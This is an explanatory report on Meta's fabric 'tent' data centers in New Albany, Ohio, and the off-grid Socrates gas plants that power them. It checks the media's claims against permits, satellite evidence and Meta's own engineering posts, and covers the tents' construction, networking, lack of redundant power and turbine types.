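# Meta's tent data centers and their on-site gas power

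## What was reported in June 2026, and where did it come from?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is housing part of its newest AI computing equipment in tents in New Albany, Ohio, east of Columbus. The tents, which Meta calls "rapid deployment structures", are long buildings made of fabric stretched over metal frames. The pipeline company Williams has been building two gas-fired power plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, next to the tents to supply Meta's servers.

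On 5 June 2026, Tom's Hardware presented all this to a general readership in a short news story, *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*. The headline ended "structures take three months to build and use jet engines for power". The writer, Jowi Morales, reported that Meta had built or was building three data centers of this kind, one of them in Tennessee. At New Albany, five conventional buildings had taken two to three years. Meta had then put up five tents there of about 125,000 square feet each, a little more than two American football fields. Morales wrote that construction began in April 2026 and that satellite images already showed the structures complete. On-site turbines would provide the electricity permanently, without the public grid.

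### Data centers, megawatts and the meter

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. In training, a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts a recent training run for a leading model at about 100 septillion calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. To finish in a reasonable time, companies divide the work among hundreds of thousands of specialized chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Using a trained model to answer users' requests, called inference, also takes chips and power.

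Operators pack these chips tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a cabinet-like rack a little over two meters tall holds 72 of Nvidia's GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack. Fewer than ten such racks would use a megawatt (MW), not counting cooling. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly Seattle's average power consumption.

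Electricity is the usual measure of these sites because the supply limits how many chips can run and largely decides where companies build. Outsiders can also estimate it from satellite photos of the cooling equipment, which stands outdoors. Analysts most often give IT power, which is the electricity the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and losses.

In an engineering post of 29 September 2025, Meta described how its own clusters had grown. In late 2023 its engineers built two clusters of 24,000 H100s each. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that has become a common yardstick. They sized each cluster to use all the power in one data center building, typically in the low tens of megawatts. Next they emptied five working data centers to make a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. Even a full Meta site of five or more buildings provides only a small fraction of a gigawatt, and Meta wanted a gigawatt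 for its next cluster, Prometheus. So it spread Prometheus over several conventional buildings, "several weatherproof tents" and neighboring colocation facilities, which are data centers where it rents space.

By late summer 2026 Prometheus was about half that size. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a directory entry updated on 2 October 2026, lists 471 MW of IT power as operational, meaning that the servers are powered and running. That supports computing capacity equal to an estimated 536,000 H100s, and Epoch AI projects 1,022 MW for the third quarter of 2028. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis count 27 data centers on six campuses and more than 3 GW, which must include a good deal of unbuilt capacity. Epoch AI also counts 27 buildings, but it places them along the New Albany Business Park, while Kan and colleagues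 place one campus 75 to 80 kilometers from the rest, so the two lists probably do not cover quite the same buildings.

An electricity meter sits where a site's wires meet the grid's, and everything on the customer's side is behind the meter. Behind-the-meter power is electricity that comes from generators on or beside the site and never passes through the utility's meter. The term applies whether or not the site also has a grid connection. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 250 MW of its own generation behind the meter, which still imports 750 MW from the grid at full load. Other sites only export their surplus, but they are still connected to the grid through the plant. Off-grid is a narrower term for a site with no working grid connection at all. People in the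 industry use the terms interchangeably, as Holbrook and colleagues complain, even though an off-grid site has no utility to supply it if its plant fails.

Ohio's regulator for new power plants approved the first two Socrates plants, Socrates South in June 2025 and Socrates North on 18 September 2025, at 200 MW each. It described both as "behind-the-meter" and not physically connected to the grid, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025) and the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025). They are off-grid in the strict sense, so Tom's Hardware was right on this point.

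### From a newsletter to a headline

Almost everything Tom's Hardware reported about the tents came from Michael Thomas, the founder and chief executive of Cleanview, a company that tracks data center and energy projects and sells the data. On 4 June 2026 he sent Cleanview subscribers *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. He also posted nearly the same text on X with a different opening.

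Both drew on *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's longer study of 59 data center projects that plan to generate their own electricity. Thomas went through hundreds of permits, securities filings, utility filings and press releases, and checked the state of construction on Airbus satellite images. This method is sound, and air permits often list equipment that press releases leave out. The newsletter also advertised the study, whose full version costs $4,900, and this may be part of the reason its title mentions "Mad Max". Tom's Hardware referred to permits "seen by Cleanview Energy", so its story retells Thomas's findings and does not independently confirm them.

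The Tom's Hardware headline combined Meta's tents with jet engines that Thomas had attributed to other companies, making the engines appear to be Meta's. Thomas wrote that Meta had signed a ten-year deal with Williams for a pair of 200 MW off-grid power plants. He mentioned jet engines once, in a closing anecdote about telling a reporter of "these tents and other companies powering their data centers with jet engines". The reporter replied that it was like a scene out of *Mad Max*. Below the Tom's Hardware headline, Morales wrote only of "turbines" until his last paragraph, where he mentioned jet engines just before the reporter's remark.

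In a companion newsletter, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Thomas described other developers who planned to reuse engines that had once powered Boeing 747s, and a site in Virginia where people living a few hundred feet away say the turbines sound like jet engines. Jet engines and power-plant turbines are easy to confuse because a jet engine is itself a gas turbine. It burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. Some power-plant turbines, called aeroderivative turbines, are adapted from aircraft engines. Neither the newsletter nor Tom's Hardware named the turbine models at New Albany, so their reports don't establish whether Williams installed any of that type.

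The phrase "across the US" matches the opening line of the X post, in which Thomas wrote of "dozens of massive tents at campuses across the US". That line is not in the newsletter, where he counted five tents at New Albany, mentioned a Tennessee project and gave a total of three tent data centers. He did not identify the third, which could be in another town or on a second campus at New Albany.

The phrase "three months" does not appear in either of Thomas's texts. He wrote that, according to city permits, Meta "started building" the five tents between April and June of 2026, and that satellite images showed them all built. Tom's Hardware seems to have turned that range of dates into a duration, though Thomas was writing on 4 June, at most a little over two months after the first start date. He said only that the strategy had helped cut the time to build computing capacity in half. Going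 from two or three years to three months would shorten the work by a factor of eight to twelve, so the two claims cannot describe the same thing. Both can be true only if the three months cover the shell, the bare structure before power, cooling and servers work, and the halving covers the whole job up to running computers.

Morales wrote that Meta took its inspiration from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had built a data center of 100,000 chips in 19 days in 2024. But Epoch AI gives 122 days for the construction of xAI's first Memphis cluster, Colossus 1, so the 19 days presumably cover only part of that work.

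Tom's Hardware also repeated Thomas's national forecast that behind-the-meter capacity for data centers will grow from about 2 GW in mid-2026 to as much as 13 GW by the end of 2027. Morales included the condition that projects stay on schedule, but did not mention the lower forecast in Cleanview's companion piece, which was 5 GW if permit delays continue.

Three of the reported claims are specific enough to check against permits, images and company documents. The first is that Meta can put up a tent in about three months, though this doesn't include how long the servers inside then take to start working. The second is that jet engines, in some sense of the term, generate the power at New Albany. The third is that Meta is building this way at several places around the country.

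### What Meta had already disclosed

All of this was already public in June 2026, and Morales mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had announced the strategy the year before. The first detailed account was *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), which SemiAnalysis published on 11 July 2025. It reported that Zuckerberg had abandoned the company's established approach to data centers and was building multibillion-dollar GPU clusters in tents. The article included images from that month, reported the name Prometheus, citing sources in Meta's infrastructure organization, and described the plan with Williams for two 200 MW gas plants.

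SemiAnalysis wrote that the tents drew power from substations Meta already had on the site, and so from the grid, and that Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days. Eleven months later, Thomas described tents running on off-grid plants. Both can be correct, because the state had approved the Socrates South plant only the month before the SemiAnalysis article, so it could not yet have powered anything.

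Meta's own statements followed within days. On 14 July, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the first of several giant clusters was called Prometheus and was "coming online in '26" (Bloomberg Law, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers*, 2025). In a Facebook post that day, he cited SemiAnalysis's prediction that Meta would be the first AI lab with a cluster above 1 GW, but Quartz pointed out that he did not comment on the tents. He discussed them in a video interview released the next day, The Information's *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook* (2025). He said he had not wanted his infrastructure team to spend four years on concrete buildings, so "we're basically building these weatherproof tents" and assembling the networks and GPU clusters inside them. Thomas later found that the conventional buildings at New Albany took two to three years, so Zuckerberg's four-year baseline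 makes the time saved look larger.

That same month, a Meta spokesperson confirmed the New Albany tents to the business magazine Fast Company. Its article *Meta is using tents to build its giant AI data centers* gives the official name and describes the tents as long rectangular buildings of waterproof, puncture-proof fabric on an aluminum frame. The magazine reported tents only as a possibility for Hyperion, the even larger cluster that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta told Business Insider that tents would hold only part of Hyperion, and repeated this in its September engineering post.

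Meta's own statements, as well as Thomas's images, are therefore evidence that the tents exist. The 2025 accounts don't support the claims about the three months or the jet engines. In June 2026, Thomas added the permit dates, the size of the tents, satellite evidence of finished structures, the Tennessee project and the near completion of the two gas plants.

Thomas counted five tents, a figure that Tom's Hardware repeated, but Meta was putting up eighteen at New Albany. Epoch AI also counted five beside Socrates South when it examined the site on 18 May 2026, and judged them structurally complete but not operational. By 31 August it counted six there, so the sixth may have been unfinished when Thomas looked. Epoch AI identifies twelve more tents to the north, in two groups of six. Ten of those already had roofs on 18 May, more than two weeks before the newsletter went out.

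## How is a tent data center built, and what does it leave out?

Meta's engineers call the tents "DCTypeT". The T stands for "tensile-membrane structure", after the tightly stretched fabric. Meta's article *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (5 December 2025) is the fullest public account of how a tent works and how it can fail. It describes a tent at an unnamed site that drew its power from a substation and seems to have been running in 2025, before any of the eighteen that Epoch AI lists at New Albany. The later tents probably have much the same layout inside, but they get their electricity from the Socrates plants.

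### The structure

Meta has not described the tents' foundations, but the equipment is heavy enough to need a solid floor. STRUCTURE magazine's *Design Parameters for Data Center Facilities* warns that a 3,000-pound rack can exceed what a building can carry, because engineers often design the floor before anyone knows which racks will stand on it. Meta's racks are becoming much heavier than that. In October 2025 Dan Rabinovitsj, a Meta vice president for hardware, said the company had to design a new tug to move racks with the mass of an African elephant, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025). The racks in a tent probably stand on a concrete slab on the ground, in which case the frame does not carry their weight.

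The aluminum frame can be light because, apart from the fabric, it mainly has to bear wind and snow. The roof is pitched and has vents, and Fast Company compared its profile to a mushroom. In infrared drone video from 31 August 2026, Epoch AI saw bright vents on the four southern tents it judged to be working and dark vents on the two beside them. At least some of the servers' heat therefore leaves through the roof as warm air.

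Much of the heavy machinery stands outdoors. Patel and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Meta was using prefabricated modules for power and cooling, and satellite images from January 2026 show partly installed equipment of this kind along one side of five tents. A factory can assemble and test such modules while crews are still preparing the site. Meta, then called Facebook, tried something similar more than a decade earlier. *Facebook's prefab data center concept*, in Building Design+Construction, reported that the company had developed a "Rapid Deployment Data Center" from modular parts for an extension in Luleå, Sweden, and expected to cut its usual construction schedule roughly in half. The tents have a similar official name, "rapid deployment structures".

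How the tents are cooled is less clear, and Epoch AI lists the cooling at Prometheus as unknown. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's newest account of the cluster, mentions closed-loop liquid cooling, in which the same liquid keeps circulating between the hot chips and a heat exchanger. In halls designed for AI, pipes then carry the heat out of the building, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. In older halls without such pipes, Meta surrounds each pair of GPU racks with four racks of cooling equipment that release the heat into the room air. Warm roof vents would fit either the second method or a tent that pipes most of its heat outside and ventilates the rest, so the infrared video does not show which method the tents use.

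The servers are the same kind that Meta uses elsewhere at Prometheus. Lee and colleagues describe a system based on Nvidia's GB200 in which 72 GPUs across two racks work as a single accelerator. A newer version fits all 72 into one rack. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster uses B300 chips, which belong to the newer generation.

According to the engineers, electricity reaches the tent by overhead lines on poles alongside the building. It passes through 14 medium-voltage switches, then through transformers that lower the voltage, and then along metal conductors to the racks. Nine of the switches feed servers, three feed fans and other cooling equipment, and two feed the network. Meta can add a fifteenth switch if it wants four more rows of equipment.

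A conventional Meta data center is much larger than a tent. For about a decade, Meta used a single blueprint, a set of halls that form an "H" from above. It replaced that blueprint in 2024 with a design better suited to AI, and a year later it turned to tents. All three types now stand at New Albany. Measured AI puts the total area of the five conventional buildings there at 2.5 million square feet, or 500,000 each, which is four times the floor area of a tent.

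### One tent in numbers

Epoch AI's estimates for Prometheus before and after the first four of the eighteen tents started up give a rough size for one tent.

| | Before | After | Increase | Per tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 368 MW | 471 MW | 103 MW | about 26 MW |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 419,000 | 536,000 | 117,000 | about 29,000 |
| Capital cost | $13.9 billion | $17.8 billion | $3.9 billion | about $1 billion |

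Epoch AI's figure of 26 MW per tent is close to Meta's own. In their December 2025 article, Meta's engineers gave a tent's capacity as 30 MW of server racks. Both numbers also fit the power supply. Six tents sharing a 200 MW plant get 33 MW each, and if the servers use 26 MW, a little over a fifth is left for cooling and losses. Epoch AI may have calculated its figure from the size of the plant in this way. It also projects 51 MW for two tents at another Meta site in Montgomery, Alabama, which is almost the same per tent, but that number presumably comes from the same method and adds little support.

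Thomas gives each tent's area as 125,000 square feet. At 26 MW per tent, that is about 206 watts per square foot, or 2.2 kilowatts per square meter, equivalent to more than one household space heater on every square meter of floor. Measured AI counts seven tents totaling 1.3 million square feet, or about 186,000 each, which would lower the density to around 140 watts per square foot. Thomas's figure looks more reliable because he worked from city permits and satellite images.

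Meta's engineers say their older conventional buildings hold 23 MW of servers and some newer ones hold 30 MW. In a building of 500,000 square feet, that would be 46 to 60 watts per square foot. A tent therefore holds about as much server power as a conventional building in a quarter of the floor area. The comparison is rough, since the engineers' buildings may not be the ones at New Albany. Most of the difference must come from the high-power AI racks and from moving machinery outdoors, so Meta could get much the same density under a concrete roof.

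The cost estimate is weaker than the power estimate. Epoch AI's totals come to about $38 million per megawatt before the tents started, after they started, and in its projection for 2028. Its model evidently uses the same cost per megawatt for tents and conventional buildings, so the figure of $1 billion per tent cannot show whether building with fabric saves money.

It can still be used to check the price of the chips, which Thomas put at about $60,000 each in Cleanview's newsletter. Measured AI puts the combined draw of 72 GB200 chips at about 140 kilowatts, or just under 2 kilowatts per chip, so 26 MW would run around 13,000 of them. Counting by computing capacity gives a somewhat lower number. A B300 does about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so 29,000 H100-equivalents would be just under 12,000 chips. At Thomas's price, 12,000 to 13,000 chips cost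 between $700 million and $800 million. The remaining $200 million to $300 million would have to cover the network, the power and cooling equipment, and the tent itself. That split is plausible, and the two estimates agree about as closely as such rough figures can.

### How the tents join the rest of the cluster

Twelve or thirteen thousand chips are only a small part of Prometheus. To train one large model, Meta has to make the chips in the tents work with those in its conventional buildings and in the data centers it leases.

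Chips training a model together have to combine their results repeatedly. The 72 GPUs in one system do this over direct connections, fast enough to act as one accelerator. Switches link the systems in a hall into a fabric, a network in which any chip can quickly reach any other. Meta uses two kinds of fabric at Prometheus, and Measured AI gives their upper limits as 18,432 and 20,736 GPUs. A single fabric could therefore connect more GPUs than a tent holds.

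Meta connects the fabrics of different buildings through a layer called backend aggregation, or BAG. The backend is the network that carries traffic between GPUs, separate from the one that connects servers with users and storage. In February 2026, Meta described BAG as a "super spine", a set of very large Ethernet switches that sit above the buildings' own switches and pass data between them. Kan and colleagues write that one such layer connects five or seven fabrics, depending on their type, and that a central hub links the campuses to one another.

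Meta reports a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, where a petabit is a million gigabits, and Kan and colleagues put the hub for all of Prometheus at around 22 petabits per second. Even with these capacities, the links between buildings are a bottleneck. Meta typically builds them with an "oversubscription" of 4.5 to 1, meaning that the chips in a fabric could together send 4.5 times as much data as the links leading out of it can carry. This works only if most of the traffic stays inside the fabric, so the training software has to divide a job so that the chips exchanging the most data are close together.

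Distance also adds delay, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of glass fiber. Five of the six Prometheus campuses lie within 6 kilometers of each other, so a signal between them takes at most about 30 microseconds. The sixth is 75 to 80 kilometers away, which raises the delay to as much as 400 microseconds. By comparison, Kan and colleagues give a delay of 1 to 10 microseconds inside a single network fabric.

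These delays explain why Meta uses switches with unusually large memories, or "deep buffers", for BAG. When a switch is filling up, it sends the sender a pause message so that no data gets lost. Data keeps arriving while the message travels to the sender and the last data sent travels to the switch. On a single link of 800 gigabits per second over 6 kilometers, this takes 60 microseconds, during which about 6 megabytes arrive. Over 80 kilometers, about 80 megabytes arrive, and a large switch has hundreds of such links.

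Delay also limits the kinds of training Meta can do across its sites. In synchronous training, all the chips combine their results after each step before starting the next, so every chip waits for the slowest. In asynchronous training, groups of chips keep working without waiting and merge their results later. Kan and colleagues conclude that the distances at Prometheus force Meta to use asynchronous methods between remote sites. Meta can run pretraining, the first and largest phase, synchronously in one region. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and improves from the results, is much easier to spread across sites.

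Lee and colleagues make the broader claim that about a million GPUs will eventually function "in lockstep". If that claim includes the distant campus and applies to every kind of training, it is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Kan and colleagues. The tents themselves are less of a problem because, according to Epoch AI, all eighteen are within the New Albany Business Park, where the delays are short.

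Meta is still expanding the network. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, presented switches that carry 102.4 terabits per second, twice as much as the previous generation, and Meta's first liquid-cooled rack for network equipment.

### A single power feed

Meta gave up redundancy, the spare equipment that keeps a site running when a part fails, for speed and simplicity. Most large data centers have diesel generators that take over when the grid goes down, but Patel and colleagues saw none at the tents in July 2025.

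The tents still appear to have no backup generators. The best evidence is the engineers' article from that December, which explains that a tent loses all power when its one supply fails. Working backup generators would prevent that. Data Centre Magazine (2026) also wrote in January that the tents had no backup diesels, though it may have taken this from SemiAnalysis. Later images show diesel generators only at the power plants. On 19 August 2026 a drone filmed three small ones running at Socrates North, where the turbines were still off. According to Measured AI, the original plans for Socrates South included eight 500-kilowatt diesel generators for starting the plant from cold. Together they would produce 4 MW, less than a sixth of what the servers in one tent use.

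The only backup is at the racks and the power plants. Battery units beside the racks of the newer GPU systems can bridge a short interruption. The Socrates plants have batteries and spare generating capacity, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. These can make up for a failed turbine, but not for a break in the line between the plant and the tent.

In 2025, a few months before Meta's engineers published their article, an excavator damaged a power pole, and Meta had to cut the electricity to one of its data centers. The engineers did not say outright that the data center was a tent, but they told the story to introduce the tents' weaknesses. One weakness is that damage to any one pole or overhead conductor can black out the whole structure. The engineers called this a "textbook single point of failure", meaning a part whose loss stops everything, and said that Meta continues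 to accept it because demand for AI computing leaves no time to build in the usual way.

The tent's power supply is less redundant than that of the conventional buildings, starting at the substation. In the arrangement described, two sets of switchgear, A and B, supply two conventional buildings and a tent. Each conventional building connects to both sets, but the tent connects only to B. If B fails, the tent loses power while the other buildings keep running on A. If A fails, B has to supply all three, although Meta designed it for only two at full load. If the three need more power than B can supply, Meta shuts down the tent, because the conventional buildings host more services and have stricter reliability commitments.

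A tent also leaves out the second power path that each network switch has in a conventional building, where no single electrical fault should turn a network switch off. The network switches that connect a tent's servers stand in two rows, and both rows get their power through one medium-voltage switch and one transformer.

The engineers described two accidents at conventional data centers to show what could go wrong. In March 2022 a component on the utility's side failed, causing an explosion and a fire at the substation, and restoring the A supply took two days. In September 2023 both transformers at another site's substation overheated. The site lost the A and B supplies together, and repairs took three months. No servers lost power in either case because other switchgear took over. A tent that depended on the second substation might have stood idle for those three months, with about a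 billion dollars' worth of equipment inside.

It is unclear how far this applies to the tents beside the Socrates plants. Meta has not published their wiring, and power from a gas plant next door avoids the long route through the utility's network. But each group of six tents uses, or is due to use, a single plant, and neither plant has a grid connection to fall back on. A fault where power leaves the plant could conceivably stop all six tents at once.

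### Limiting the damage with software

Because the building cannot protect its servers, Meta tries to arrange its software so that losing a tent does little harm elsewhere. This matters because Meta's data centers also run Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and many programs depend on one another.

Meta's engineers divide a tent into ten failure domains, which are groups of equipment that are likely to fail together. Each domain has 3 MW of servers. A region, which is a group of neighboring data center buildings, has enough spare capacity to lose one domain without users noticing. Losing two at the same time would probably take down the whole region, since some databases would lose two of their three copies and stop accepting changes. When a tent loses power, all ten domains fail at once. A tent can account for about a quarter of a region's capacity, which is more than Meta keeps in reserve.

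In the worst case, one failed medium-voltage switch could stop the cooling and force the entire tent to shut down. If that tent hosted the programs that control the region, the other buildings would stop being useful too. The shared storage might then lose more copies of its data than it can tolerate, and training would halt across several regions.

One remedy is to keep the most important services out of the tents. This is hard because a service in a safe building may rely on another in a tent. Meta has thousands of services, so it uses software that records which programs call which others and maps the dependencies.

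When a program runs as several copies, their placement can determine whether it survives a power failure. The engineers' example is Zelos, a small but critical storage system that other control software depends on. Zelos runs as five copies and needs at least three to work. If Meta spreads the copies over different electrical switches, Zelos can survive the loss of any one switch. But if all of those switches are in one tent, a power cut there takes out all five copies. Spreading them across buildings is safer. In a region with four buildings, one building has to hold two copies, and losing it leaves exactly three. Zelos keeps working, but until Meta restores the missing copies, it would stop if another copy failed or was taken offline for an update.

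Meta also needs to be able to move programs around. Its cluster manager, Twine, can shift work to another building or region after a failure, if programmers have not tied their software to particular machines. In an emergency, Meta can free up capacity by switching off app features that need a lot of computing power. It tests these measures in drills, known internally as "storms", in which engineers disconnect or power down parts of the infrastructure.

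Spare capacity is affordable for ordinary servers, but keeping a second tent full of GPUs in case the first fails would cost another billion dollars. The engineers instead suggest using smaller failure domains for GPUs and matching them to the groups in which the chips train, so that one fault disrupts as few groups as possible.

Power cuts also do less harm to training than to a social network, because no user is waiting for an answer. A training program regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last saved point, so a power cut wastes computing time but seldom destroys the work itself. Large training runs stop often anyway. Lee and colleagues report that Meta had about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours when it trained Muse Wonder, a family of models, at Prometheus. For a job using all 13,000 or so chips in a tent, that is about one every three and a half hours. Meta still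 spent more than 85 percent of pretraining time and more than 90 percent of reinforcement learning time on useful training, a measure called "goodput". It has since raised the interval between interruptions to more than 54,000 GPU-hours.

Those runs came from the first phase of Prometheus, so they are weak evidence of how the newer tents perform. An ordinary interruption is also much smaller than the loss of a tent, since it usually begins with a single faulty machine that Meta can replace with a spare. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), citing figures from Meta that The Register published, reports that more than 11 percent of the accelerators at Prometheus have either failed or are standing idle as spares. If the cluster has something over 200,000 chips, as Epoch AI estimates, 11 percent is nearly twice the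 number in a tent. Not all of those chips could replace the ones in a lost tent, because some are broken and some of the working spares may be in the tent that has lost its power.

Meta's engineers are candid about the risk, and their measures are sensible, but they gave no record of how often the tents had gone offline. Rachel Peterson, who heads Meta's data centers, has described the strategy as "taking thoughtful risks". That seems fair for a company that mainly wants to train models, but Meta's own analysis is a reason to keep services that must always be available to users in other buildings.

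### Storms, leaks and security

Weather is the more obvious worry about a tent. Data Centre Magazine raised questions about resilience and "environmental vulnerability", but little public information is available to answer them.

Zuckerberg called the tents weatherproof, Fast Company called them "hurricane-proof", and Measured AI writes of "hurricane-rated engineering". Engineers rate a structure for a particular wind speed and weight of snow, but none of the three gives a wind speed, so their descriptions can't be checked. Meta's tents have no public wind or snow rating, and these sources don't name a manufacturer whose data sheets might include one. Thomas read the city permits for their dates and did not report any design loads.

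Building codes offer some indirect reassurance. A proposal for model code text that the Florida Building Commission has published requires engineers to calculate wind loads for "every building or structure" by a national standard, with no general exception for fabric. The snow rule is similar but exempts certain temporary structures, so a tent's legal status may matter. The proposal is not Ohio's code, and it does not show what Meta's engineers assumed. Data Centre Magazine describes the tents as temporary housing for servers while Meta builds permanent facilities, but a ten-year contract for their electricity suggests that Meta expects to use them for a good while.

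The site also provides a little evidence of how the tents withstand weather. Epoch AI saw a finished roof on one of the northern tents in October 2025 and on five of them by 18 January 2026. All twelve northern tents looked complete at the end of August. At least five shells therefore stood through half an Ohio winter, a spring and a summer with no damage obvious from above. However, satellite images would not show a small tear or leak, and so short a period is little evidence of how the tents would withstand a rare storm.

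The only public assurance against leaks is Meta's description of the fabric as waterproof and puncture-proof. In any building with a membrane roof, leaks are more likely at the seams, the vents and the places where cables and pipes pass through the wall. Meta has not published test results for any of these. Liquid cooling can also leak inside the tent, but conventional buildings with the same racks have the same risk.

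Physical security is equally hard to judge from outside. A fabric that resists punctures from hail or flying debris may not resist a person with a knife, and Meta has not said what is behind the fabric. Security would also depend heavily on fences, guards and cameras, for which there is no public specification either. Meta encrypts the links between its BAG switches, so someone who tapped a fiber between campuses could not simply read the traffic, but this does not protect the chips themselves. Anyone with an infrared camera on a drone can also see which tents are running.

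## What generates the electricity, and are these jet engines?

Socrates South, the gas plant beside the six southern tents, has fifteen gas turbines and fifteen piston engines. Socrates North is getting the same number of each, though Williams was still building it on 2 October 2026, according to Miller (2026), in *Tuesday hearing about a gas-fired power plant in Licking County*. The turbines work on the same principle as jet engines, but they are industrial models designed for use on the ground.

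### How a gas turbine works

A compressor at the front of the machine draws in air and uses rows of spinning blades to squeeze it to many times its normal pressure. The air then flows into a combustion chamber, where it burns with natural gas in a continuous flame. The hot gas expands through more rows of blades, pushing them around to spin a shaft. Much of the shaft's power drives the compressor. The rest turns a generator, in which a spinning magnet produces current in coils of wire.

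A jet engine produces hot gas in the same way but uses the energy differently. Its turbine takes only enough energy from the gas to drive the compressor and, on an airliner, the large fan at the front. The gas then shoots out of the back, and the fan and exhaust push the aircraft forward. A power plant doesn't need thrust, so its turbine uses as much of the energy as possible to turn the shaft.

Jet engines are similar enough to power-plant gas turbines that manufacturers can convert them into generating units called aeroderivative turbines. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes an aeroderivative as "simply a jet engine bolted to the ground". The manufacturer extends the shaft, attaches a generator, adds mufflers to the intake and exhaust, and connects a fuel supply. GE Vernova bases its turbines on GE's jet engines, Siemens Energy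 on Rolls-Royce's, and Mitsubishi Power on Pratt & Whitney's.

An industrial turbine doesn't have to fly, so it can be heavier. It usually burns fuel at a lower temperature and has a simpler design, which makes it cheaper to maintain but slower to start and somewhat less efficient. A piston engine works more like a car engine. Gas burns in cylinders and pushes pistons, which turn a crankshaft connected to the generator.

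Pandey and colleagues give typical figures for each type:

| Type | Origin | Output per unit | Cold start to full power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | Aircraft engine | 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | Good at full load, lower at part load |
| Industrial turbine | Designed for the ground | 5–50 MW | About 20 minutes | Lower at its best than an aeroderivative |
| High-speed piston engine | Similar to diesel backup generators | 3–5 MW | About 10 minutes | Better than turbines at 50–80% load |
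| Medium-speed piston engine | Similar to ship engines | 7–20 MW | About 10 minutes | Better than turbines at 50–80% load |
| Large combined-cycle plant | Designed for power stations | Up to about a gigawatt | 30 minutes or more | Over 60% at best |

### The equipment at Socrates South

Most of the plant's output comes from twelve turbines made by Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary unrelated to solar power. Nine are Titan 130s and three are larger Titan 250s. The plant also has three Siemens SGT-400 turbines and fifteen Caterpillar G3520 piston engines.

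Sources disagree about the number of Titan 250s. Global Energy Monitor's *Socrates South Power Generation Project*, an entry in a database of gas plants, lists only two. Sources also differ slightly on the generators' nameplate capacities, or official maximum outputs.

| Model | Units | Measured AI | Pandey and colleagues | Global Energy Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 9 | 153 MW | 148.5 MW | 153 MW |
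| Solar Titan 250 | 3 (or 2) | 69 MW | 69 MW | 46 MW (2 units) |
| Siemens SGT-400 | 3 | 48 MW | 42.9 MW | 48 MW |
| Caterpillar G3520 | 15 | 37.5 MW | 46.5 MW | 37.5 MW |
| Total | 30 (or 29) | 307.5 MW | 306.9 MW | 284.5 MW |

Global Energy Monitor's database entry appears to be missing one turbine, because its unit numbers skip P025. The entry, which takes most of its turbine data from the plant's air permit application, numbers the Titan 130s P016 to P024, the Titan 250s P026 and P027, and the Siemens turbines P028 to P030. Adding one more Titan 250, at 23 MW, would fill the gap and raise the total to exactly 307.5 MW.

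Other evidence suggests there are three Titan 250s. According to the Barron's article *Meta Data Center Filings Reveal Surprising AI Winners*, regulatory documents list twelve turbines from a Caterpillar subsidiary. Nine are Titan 130s, which leaves three. Cleanview also found three Titan 250s in the siting board's documents, and it counted fifteen turbines of all kinds in a satellite image from April 2026. Global Energy Monitor most likely missed one of the three when it copied the list.

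None of these turbines is an aeroderivative. Solar Turbines' *Titan 250 Turbomachinery Package Specification* describes the Titan 250 as a generator set for oil and gas and power generation. Pandey and colleagues list Solar's Titan series among the most common turbines designed from scratch for stationary use, and they put the Siemens SGT-400 in the same class. The evidence for the SGT-400 is thinner because it rests on that classification, but the classification is unlikely to be wrong about such a common machine. The turbines are also smaller than typical aeroderivatives.

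The term "jet engines" in the Tom's Hardware headline is therefore a mistake, unless it covers every gas turbine. Even then, it would leave out the piston engines, which make up half of the plant's generators but only about an eighth of its nameplate capacity. Some other companies do use converted aircraft engines at their data centers. Williams' public fact sheet *Socrates North and South Power Solution* (2025) mentions "natural gas turbine and engine technology", where "engine" refers to the Caterpillar piston engines.

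### Why a 200 MW plant needs 307.5 MW of generators

The siting board lets Socrates South deliver at most 200 MW, according to Measured AI, and Williams has committed to supply the same amount. The plant's nameplate capacity is over 50 percent higher than that, for two reasons.

Hot weather is one reason the plant can produce less than its nameplate capacity. A turbine's compressor takes in a roughly fixed volume of air, and hot air is less dense, so the turbine takes in less air by mass and produces less power. Measured AI puts the plant's output at 258 MW at 95 °F (35 °C), which is 16 percent below nameplate.

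Because the plant is off-grid, the remaining 58 MW has to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Williams follows a rule known as N+1+1, which means having enough units to meet demand (N), plus one to take over after a sudden failure and another to cover for one under maintenance. If two Titan 250s, the largest units, were out on a 95 °F day, the plant would lose at most 46 MW and could still deliver 212 MW.

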